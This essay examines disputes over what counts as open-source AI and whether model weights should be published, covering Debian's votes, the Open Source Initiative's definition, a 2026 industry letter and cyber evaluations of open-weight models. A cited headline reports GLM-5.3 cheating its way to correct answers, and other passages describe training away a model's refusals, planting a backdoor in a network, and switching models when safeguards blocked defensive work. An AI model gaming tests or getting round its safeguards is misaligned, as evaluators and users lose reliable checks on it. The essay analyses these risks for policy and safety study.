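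Zhou's rule was awkward to apply even in old, simple cases. GNU Backgammon uses a neural network to play, and *Re: Proposal* (2025) quotes Stefano Zacchiroli, who had looked into how its makers trained it. The training program was apparently available under the GPL. The training data were apparently available too, but had no licence. Zacchiroli thought that copyright very likely did not cover the data. Debian would have had to decide whether it agreed before it could apply the rule, even though the program's makers seem to have hidden nothing.

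Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was not ready to vote and that people with other opinions had had too little time to draft alternatives. Nobody knew which packages the rule would affect, either. Zhou wanted to scan the whole archive for files that might contain a model, and sketched a program that would flag files for a person to check, such as any structured text file with more than 1,000 numbers. Sam Hartman had drafted another option, which did not have enough seconds to reach the ballot. He withdrew it the same day, explaining in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) that he wanted to make an accidental vote less likely.

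Zhou also planned a demonstration. He would use a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive computer, to plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger) in a small neural network, then invite people to repair the network by editing its weights. If weights are the preferred form for making modifications, someone should be able to do this. The test is somewhat unfair to the Initiative, which requires training code as well as weights, and people who modify models normally train them further instead of editing weights by hand. But it does raise a practical worry that Debian, which distributes software to many users, would have difficulty correcting a compromised model if it had never had the material used to make it.

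In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether contributors may use AI tools in their work. Of eight proposals, a statement called "Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat every other option head to head. The statement neither endorses nor prohibits the tools, and it holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. It does not decide whether a model without its training data is free software. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists the seconds for each option. Three of the developers who seconded Zhou's strict proposal in 2025 also seconded the winning statement, and a fourth seconded an option that asked Debian to reject the tools as far as practical. Seconding helps to put an option on the ballot and need not mean full support. Still, the overlap suggests that developers can favour a strict standard for what Debian calls free while accepting the use of AI tools to make it.

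### A gate or a scale

The Initiative rejects the idea that openness comes in degrees, which some people hope will settle the argument over data. A draft on its own forum, *An explanation of why there is no “degree of open”*, compares users of restricted software to prisoners. It argues that a prisoner allowed to walk in the yard for an hour a day is less deprived than one in chains, but that neither is free. The Initiative's later post, *There are no “Degrees of Open”*, drops the comparison but reaches the same conclusion. It denies that a system can be "80% open" and warns that blurring the line would let companies keep central control while appearing open.

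A researcher who had helped with the Initiative's consultation objected in *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, a discussion on the same forum, that academics find it easier to think of openness as a composite notion that comes in degrees. The researcher added that even licences with some limits on use are perfectly usable for research. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, made a similar complaint in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. He accused the Initiative of a "one size fits all" approach and asked it to help define the spectrum of openness instead.

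Tse and colleagues, in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, misstate the Initiative's position in this dispute. They name the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework as recognised approaches and state that both treat openness as a spectrum. The Model Openness Framework does, with its three classes, but the definition has no grades and sets the same requirements for everything it covers. The mistake has little effect on their argument, which concerns the risks of publishing weights, whatever the release is called. They also write that most frontier models with public weights should be called "open-weight" and not "open source", a modest position given that Z.ai publishes such models.

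Much of this disagreement would disappear if people used "open source" only for releases that pass a fixed test and "openness" for how much a developer shares. The Initiative's forum post comes close to this view. It grants that projects that meet the definition differ in how they are run and what they promise, and that the restrictions on those that don't meet it vary in degree, which it calls degrees of deprivation. People deciding whether to use or regulate a model need to know how restricted it is. DeepSeek-R1 and a fully closed model both fail the definition, but a hospital can run R1 on its own computers, and DeepSeek can't withdraw it.

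The Open Source Initiative can read a software licence and decide whether it grants the required freedoms, but its definition for AI also requires a judgement of degree. Someone must decide whether the information about the data is "sufficiently detailed" and whether a rebuilt system would be "substantially equivalent". The Initiative has said that it will review only legal documents, not individual systems, which leaves the decision to developers and their critics.

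### Purists and pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA

*Open AI in the Wild* studied people who download and run models, whereas the people who write definitions mostly focus on the developer's release. Woohyeuk Lee and three colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin collected posts made on r/LocalLLaMA between 10 March 2023, soon after Meta released the first Llama model, and 30 January 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. After removing bots and trivial remarks, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. A program grouped the posts into 56 topics. The team chose 23 of these, then selected heavily discussed threads to read. Lee sorted what people had written into themes, a method called thematic coding.

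Lee and his colleagues found two kinds of purist, who both wanted to protect the established meaning of "open source" but drew opposite conclusions from it. Some held that people must be able to rebuild the model, so its makers must publish weights, code and data. Others reasoned from the customs of software licensing, under which a free program has never needed free icons or artwork, provided that users can substitute their own. They treated weights as the same sort of asset and concluded that a system could be open source even if only the code that runs the model was public. Few people outside the forum seem to hold this view, and it would make the term almost useless for comparing models, but it shows that accepting the established definition does not settle which models count as open source.

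One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless" because so few people could afford to retrain it, and valued the weights much more. Others thought Meta's releases kept to the "spirit" of open source, and did not mind limits on commercial use set far above what an individual or ordinary business was likely to earn. The pragmatists knew that data and code were missing and had decided they could do without them.

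This gives the Initiative some support, since these users do modify weights and seldom want the training data. But the study can't show how common each view was. Lee did all the coding, although the team met regularly to question his decisions. Everyone in the sample had chosen to join a single forum about running models at home, and threads with many comments probably contain a disproportionate number of quarrels. The paper also describes its sample inconsistently, first as 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and later as 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The smaller number of comments may be the number Lee coded, but the paper does not explain the difference in posts. The study is best read as a description of the positions people had taken by early 2025.

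### Openwashing and the European exemption

Critics accuse companies of openwashing when they call a release open but withhold what people expect from an open release. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study the openness of language models, described the practice in 2024. The usual example is Llama, which Meta promoted as open source.

Lee and his colleagues ask for more care with the accusation. Members of r/LocalLLaMA understood the gaps in such releases and discussed them openly, so the label hardly deceived them. That defence is much weaker outside the forum, because a minister or a company's buyer who reads "open source" in a press release has probably not compared licences.

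These terms also have legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A separate provision exempts AI systems released under such licences from the whole Act, unless its rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses or transparency apply to them.

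This test is easier to meet than the Initiative's because it requires only a summary of the training data and no training code. DeepSeek-R1's licence and published parts appear to satisfy it. Restrictive licences do not satisfy it, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* notes that the EU does not recognise Llama 2 as open source. A developer of a mid-sized model can save money and paperwork by choosing a licence that qualifies, and so has a reason to argue for a broad reading of "open source". The label brings fewer benefits for the largest models, because the exemption for general-purpose models excludes those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model.

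The exemption depends heavily on the licence, and a regulator that checks the licence will learn little about who controls the technology. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this point in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), arguing that even the most open releases leave power with the few companies that own the data centres, hold the largest collections of data and shape the standard programming tools. When outsiders build on a company's open model or tools, they may strengthen its position, since it can adopt their improvements and hire people who already know its systems. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which Widder wrote with many others, repeats the argument and gives the example of PyTorch, a model-building framework that originated at Meta. Whoever controls such a framework can influence how everyone else designs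 and tests models.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA largely accepted the facts behind this critique. One remarked that people could no longer make a good model in a garage or a small university laboratory. Many didn't mind that companies published weights for commercial reasons, so long as they kept publishing them. Members gained control over how they used the models. A therapist's patient records could stay off a company's servers, and no one could change a model overnight and break the work that depended on it. Some also saved money. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, had cost $20 in electricity at home, excluding hardware, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another worked out that an Apple computer would have to run at full load for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

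These benefits don't refute Widder and his co-authors, who were writing about who decides what companies build.

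## The arguments for and against publishing weights

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and governments have to decide whether to allow it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and US officials began to consider restricting Chinese models. This prompted the open letter that Anthropic declined to sign.

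### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet signed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see this", according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). OpenAI had signed by 25 July, when a Chinese-language report on Sina (2026) gave the total as 35. The list that IT-Online printed on 27 July had 77 names, including Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's August 2026 copy has about 270.

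The signatories ask the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. None of them promises to publish any, so a company that sells only closed models could sign without giving up much.

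Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that his company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the dangers that worry him, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses and an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret for its own army. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

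Amodei rejected the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The two sides also seem to differ over what evidence should justify a restriction. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas a pre-release test measures what a model could do before it has harmed anyone.

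Both sides stood to gain from their own advice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains why a company might profit from an idea it gives away. The company may own a "complementary asset" that becomes more valuable as the free product spreads. A software firm can give away a program and sell technical support for it. Nvidia and AMD own such an asset in their chips, and Microsoft and Amazon in the computers they rent out. This explains less about Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that they depend on selling access to closed models as much as Anthropic does.

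Critics accused Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, of wanting to shield its closed models from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected this. In August, according to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks again accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei's post partly answers this charge, since he approved of proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing. Still, his proposed limits on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they serve its business as well as their stated purpose.

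### Many eyes

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software. They argue that publishing a model should make it safer, because outsiders notice faults that a developer misses and can search harder with the weights, and people can repair the faults they find. Programmers know this as the "many eyes" argument from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which claimed that if enough people look at a program, somebody will find each bug easy to solve.

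In software, a volunteer can read a program, find the faulty line and propose a replacement, which other programmers read and users install. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) adds that such a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote soon after the controversy over OpenAI's decision to delay publishing its GPT-2 model, and they thought AI researchers on both sides had borrowed too much from computer security.

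Nobody can predict what a model will say by reading its weights the way a programmer reads code. People who have the weights can test the model as often as they like, without a host's filters, and can record what happens inside it as it answers. Such testing finds real faults, but it seldom identifies a specific part that someone can correct. The usual remedy is more training, which may change other behaviour and therefore requires more tests. The improved version also does not replace copies that people have already downloaded.

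Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't repair the copies on other people's computers. This hardly matters for some faults, because users want the repair and will install it themselves. A hospital whose model misreads dosages will install a better version as soon as it hears of one. But an attacker whose model can help with a cyberattack will keep using the old version. Testers who discover that ability have learned something useful, but their discovery doesn't remove it from the attacker's copy.

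The comparison with software therefore supports outside testing better than it supports publication, because a developer can let outsiders test a closed model without giving them the weights. Bostrom thought outsiders would help most with safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe a system is than about how well it performs. He recommended partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work. Under partial openness, however, the company chooses who gets access and what they may examine. Nobody needs its permission to test published weights. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) caution in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that publishing weights makes scrutiny possible but does not guarantee it.

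### Research that needs the weights

Scientists can answer some questions about a model only if they have its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies which ones. If the answers are worth having, at least some developers should publish their models' weights.

Michaelov and colleagues found that a closed model is good enough for showing that some system can do a task at all, or for producing a solution that people can check independently. It is much less reliable for measuring how a model behaves. A company may change a model without changing its name. They cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the experiment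 on them.

A chat service also adds hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a web search to its model, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a result. Most closed services return text without the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible answers. Someone studying medical diagnosis needs those probabilities to judge how confident the model is, because the confidence it states when asked may not match them. People who study a model's inner workings need the weights, and sometimes the training data or training code too.

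Developers could remove some of these obstacles without publishing weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a host could let researchers select an exact version of a model and promise to keep it available, though they know of none that does so with adequate assurances. A developer could also lend weights to vetted scientists. Scientists who want to know how language models work in general can often use a small or old model that is already public. Research is therefore a good reason to publish some models, but a weaker reason to publish every frontier model. The argument is strongest when scientists study behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, or make claims about a particular model that others will want to check.

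### Defenders and attackers

The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and withstand attacks. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. This follows only if defenders can't rely on closed models.

Hugging Face supplied an example that same month, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify its work as defensive. He said the company then used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly".

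This brief account comes from Hugging Face, which had signed the letter and makes its living from shared models. But the difficulty it describes is real. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, so a host that sees such a request has to guess who is asking. Anthropic could in principle give verified defenders a version with looser filters, though a company in the middle of an attack may have no time to apply. The example shows that a host's safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect, but not whether publishing GLM-5.2 helped defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers could also download it and had no reason to disclose that they used it.

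Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publication does little for attackers who could have obtained the same knowledge anyway, or who lack the skill to use it. It helps most those in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but not produce it themselves. For published weights, these are people who can run a model but could not afford to train one. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they would have known of the danger anyway, how many of them will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how easily it can spread.

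On these tests, disclosing software flaws usually favours the defender, but disclosing flaws in locks does not. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Disclosure is worse still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be hard to fix, as the locks were, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and the habit of recognising people by their voices is too useful and deeply ingrained to patch.

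Defenders might use a published model to train a detector for its output. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly for this purpose. When they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They based this on comparisons between fields, not measurements of AI attacks, and considered no benefit of publication except security.

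Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests. Bostrom had imagined a similar future, in which a destructive microorganism is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against, so someone eventually releases it if enough people have the means. The case for arming defenders is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity, where they can often repair the flaw an attacker would use, than in biology, and a single judgement on open weights cannot cover both fields.

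### Competition and user control

If every company that can train a frontier model keeps its weights private, everyone else must accept those companies' prices and rules. Published weights let many firms host or adapt the same model, which should lower prices and spread power more widely. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI. He quoted Elon Musk, who said in 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Musk endorsed the letter on the day it came out, and his company SpaceX had signed it by 27 July.

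This kind of competition may be limited to parts of the industry. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among companies that build applications, but agree with Widder that open models leave the owners of computing power dominant. Bostrom's analysis suggests the same, because once everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computers has the advantage. A chip maker can therefore sincerely favour competition among model developers without facing more competition itself.

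The signatories add that closed models are "single points of failure". Kapoor and colleagues agree that many applications built on one model may fail together, and expect customised open models to vary more in their behaviour. Bostrom, however, worried that systems copied from one template would share its flaws. Both effects are plausible, since two fine-tuned versions of a model may differ in tone and subject but still inherit the same hidden fault. A popular open-weight model can therefore become a point of failure too, and nobody can repair every copy.

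Published weights also give users the control that many members of r/LocalLLaMA valued, since nobody can change or withdraw a model they have downloaded. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, after the White House raised a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Such an outage would not have affected anyone running a downloaded model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but still considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

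The best reply is that the same shutdown would also have cut off a criminal. Users can count on keeping a downloaded model only because nobody can withdraw it, whatever they are doing with it. People who argue for user control and people who object to the lack of recall are describing the same property of published weights, but they disagree about which users to worry about.

### What a developer gives up

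Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so opponents of publishing argue that the more a model can do, the surer its developer should be that release is safe. Supporters can accept this but argue that a permanent mistake does little damage if the model cannot do serious harm, or if people could soon get the same help elsewhere.

Another objection is that anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so people deciding whether to publish should judge the model as if it had none. Supporters can reply that closed models' safeguards can fail too. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which customers weakened a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, and they warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe. But the host of a closed model can notice such a failure and fix it for everyone. Amodei himself mentions promising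 work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If such methods survive determined attempts to undo them, this objection will be much weaker.

A developer that publishes weights also sees less of what people do with them, so misuse may continue unnoticed. However, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with those companies to monitor use. Hugging Face found that seeing a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. Users with confidential records also don't want the developer to see any of their activity.

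But this objection weakens the signatories' request for rules based on demonstrated harm. When nobody observes how people use a model at home, a lack of recorded misuse is poor evidence that misuse is rare. Investigators may see an attack and never learn which model the attacker used.

Bostrom also objected that developers who share what they know advance at nearly the same speed, so the leader can't stop to make its system safer without being overtaken. He imagined a system that needed six months of safety work after it was otherwise finished. A team with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would probably lose its place to a less careful rival.

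Bostrom was writing about published code and scientific ideas, and his argument applies less directly to weights. A rival that downloads weights gets a finished model without the method for making the next one, though it can still study the model and build products on it. Bostrom also saw an opposite effect, since developers who expect to share in a winner's success have less reason to hurry. This effect depends on their trusting the winner to keep sharing, and a company that publishes this year's weights can withhold next year's. He had few reservations about sharing safety methods but was much less sure about sharing code.

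### Marginal risk

Most of the replies to these objections depend on what people could do without the release. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this question, which they call marginal risk. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. In an invented example, criminals attempt 100 attacks each year and 5 per cent succeed. If a developer publishes a model that raises the success rate to 8 per cent, the release adds 3 successful attacks a year.

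If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later anyway, the release makes a difference for only a third of a year and adds 1 successful attack in total. Defenders may also use the model during those months to stop some attacks, which have to be subtracted from the total.

| Invented case | Attacks that count | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Difference |
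|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model for a year | 100 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| An equal model after four months | about 33 | 1.67 | 2.67 | +1 |
| The same, but defenders bring success down to 6% | about 33 | 1.67 | 2 | +0.33 |
| The same, but defenders bring success down to 4% | about 33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

In the last case, the release makes people safer even though attackers use it too. A small change in how well defenders do can reverse that result, which helps explain why people with similar values disagree so sharply about releases.

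The example leaves out two things that could matter more than any number in it. A model that makes attacks easier may lead more people to attempt them. If the number of attempts in the first case rose from 100 to 150, there would be 12 successes a year instead of 5, so the release would add 7. Successful attacks also differ in severity. If one in every 1,000 killed a million people, each added success would mean 1,000 expected deaths. A low count of added attacks is therefore reassuring for phone fraud but not for pandemics.

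Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who warns of a danger from open models to take six steps. The first is to specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The second and third are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The last three are to present evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions. When the researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, they judged six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show an increased risk on its own.

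A February 2024 paper assessed the added risk from open models in two cases. It found that open image models had added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people with little skill could now produce images of a specific person on a laptop or phone, while closed models could enforce at least some limits. It found the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that improving models don't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. UK AISI has measured large jumps in cyber capability in 2026, so applying the cyber finding to current models would require new evidence.

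The answer also depends on what a release is compared with. An open-weight model may add a good deal to what attackers can do with a web search, but much less to what they can do with a closed model that has weak safeguards. Comparing each release only with the one before can also mislead. If attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time and each new model adds one percentage point, each release looks nearly harmless, but five of them would raise the rate to 10 per cent.

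Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their framework can determine whether to publish weights. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also doesn't make companies coordinate, even where it shows they should.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of the calculation. They think researchers should ignore the fact that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose two developers plan to publish equivalent models on the same day. Each can correctly calculate that its own release adds nothing, because attackers will have the other model anyway, but in the invented example the two releases together add 3 successful attacks a year.

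This objection is convincing where developers can agree to hold back, or where a government can require them all to. It is weaker when no agreement or government can restrain the other publisher. An American company that waits prevents few attacks if Moonshot publishes an equally capable model the following month, and Moonshot could say the same about its rivals. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would work only if it were global, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks some cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

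## Measuring what an open release adds

Nobody can observe marginal risk directly, because a developer either publishes a model or keeps it private, and no one sees what would have happened otherwise. Testers estimate the difference from capability tests. They decide what to compare the new model with, then test it as released and again with its refusals removed. Someone then has to judge whether a higher score means more harm, and the evidence is weakest for this step.

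### What to compare a model with

One way to measure what an open release adds is to compare it with having no model at all. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers without advanced models can already find many of the flaws those models find. For those researchers, a model mainly saves time, though it may add more for less skilled people.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models shows what it adds to the tools people can already run in private. Comparisons with closed models are harder to interpret, because testers have to decide whether to leave the closed model's safeguards on. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker with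 an ordinary account gets less from them than the scores suggest. An open-weight model that only equals a closed one in such a test may still add a good deal to what attackers can use.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain.

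The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on hacking puzzles like those used in competitions.

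Four biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written procedures, failed experiments and the planning of attacks. The retrained model beat a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. It roughly equalled Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 at finding mistakes in procedures, though it did worse than human experts there. It had a clear lead only on the test about failed experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3.

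OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and his colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

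OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss trained to be as dangerous as possible with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that it had not retrained, which exaggerates what gpt-oss added. Another choice had the opposite effect. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards worked even partly, real attackers had something weaker, and gpt-oss added more than the comparison implies. OpenAI was also already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so doing no better than o3 was a fairly undemanding standard.

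OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and it set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided on the release. It also kept the retrained weights private and described its methods only in outline, which was sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the exact result. The study still attempted the right measurement, because it tested the model after the kind of changes an attacker might make.

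### The gap on cyber tasks

By the summer of 2026 cybersecurity had become the main concern. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

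The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI trusts this result less because it has few ranges, and because a model that stops halfway may lack hacking skill or may be bad at long projects.

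The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. UK AISI had not tried to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap was probably slightly smaller than its estimate.

The institute describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and in July Kimi K3 had not repeated them. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved the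 most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, for none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after a two-week delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and had warned of the model's abilities at launch.

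CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, published its tests in October. It ran 13 simulated attacks, each with stages that depended on one another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

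| Tester | What it tested | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Irregular | Attacks in several stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |
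| CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About four months behind | American frontier models |
| Epoch AI | Its own cyber index | Six to seven months behind | Closed models |

Z.ai's 54.4 per cent and Anthropic's 50 out of 410, about 12 per cent, come from the same benchmark, but they differ so much mainly because the companies counted different things. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company averaged how far the model got on each flaw, using the best progress from three rounds combined. Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent with partial credit in the government test without completing any attack of the most severe kind. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it includes partial credit. When Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's scores in August, they noted that nobody had independently verified them.

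Anthropic's results do not show a reliable difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. If the 410 attempts were independent, the true gap on ExploitBench could range from three percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's. This range is only a rough guide, because both models faced the same few dozen flaws repeatedly. In the 100-task test, the difference was two tasks. The rise from zero since GLM-5.2 is also small in absolute terms, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar change, judging GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

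Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, which came out in June. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. So it seems that in late August anyone could download roughly the ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. This lag agrees with CAISI's estimate of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's longer estimate, which uses a different index.

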